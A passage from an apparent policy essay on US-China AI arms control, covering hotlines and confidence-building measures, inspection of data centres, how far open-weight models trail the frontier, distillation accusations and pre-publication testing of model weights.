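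Opponents of limits fear losing to a rival more than they fear an accident. Bessent says the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models is for American companies to keep their technological lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The fear is reasonable if China would ignore a limit that the United States kept, but it is a weak objection to a limit that both sides can check. A lead also does little to protect against a disaster that begins in the leader's own laboratory, as the Hugging Face attack did.

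Supporters of modest confidence-building would start with communication. War on the Rocks compares the new channel with Cold War measures such as the 1963 hotline and the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, which reduced the risk of accidental war without limiting either side's weapons. Such measures require little of either side, so they are easy to agree on and easy to leave. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing the information on its armed forces that a European agreement required. Governments can also come to treat negotiations as a substitute for results.

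The modest approach is the most realistic for now, but it addresses misunderstanding rather than the race. It would be more valuable if the two governments also used it to prepare for limits. They could begin with non-binding exercises, such as inspecting one data centre in each country and publishing how well the chip count and power accounting worked. If they later came to believe the danger was high, they wouldn't have to spend a year working out how to do inspections first.

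### Open-weight models a few months behind

A deal between the leading developers could also fail because of models that anyone can download. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best of these open-weight models trailed the frontier by about three months on average. If time horizons double every four months, a model three months behind has about 60% of the frontier's horizon. Epoch AI's estimate relied on benchmarks, and open-weight models may do better on those than in practice, so the real gap could be longer.

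If the leading AI developers pause, their lead may shrink. Suppose open-weight models are six months behind and the leaders stop for four months. If the followers keep their pace, they end up only two months behind. But some of their progress may depend on the leaders' models. In September, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. China called the charge groundless. If half of the followers' progress came from distillation, they would advance only two months during the pause and end up four months behind. The case for an American pause is therefore stronger if the accusation is true.

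If someone broke a limit on publishing model weights, the breach would be easy to detect, but nobody could recall the model by then. An agreement would therefore have to require tests before publication, which is close to what Abiri suggests the two governments discuss. China has its own reason to accept such tests, because criminals can use a Chinese model against Chinese targets.

Without such an agreement, a restriction on a closed model, such as OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities, mainly delays the spread of those abilities. If open-weight models were six months behind, a model comparable to Astra would be freely available around March 2027, and defenders of computer systems would have until then to find and fix the flaws it could exploit.
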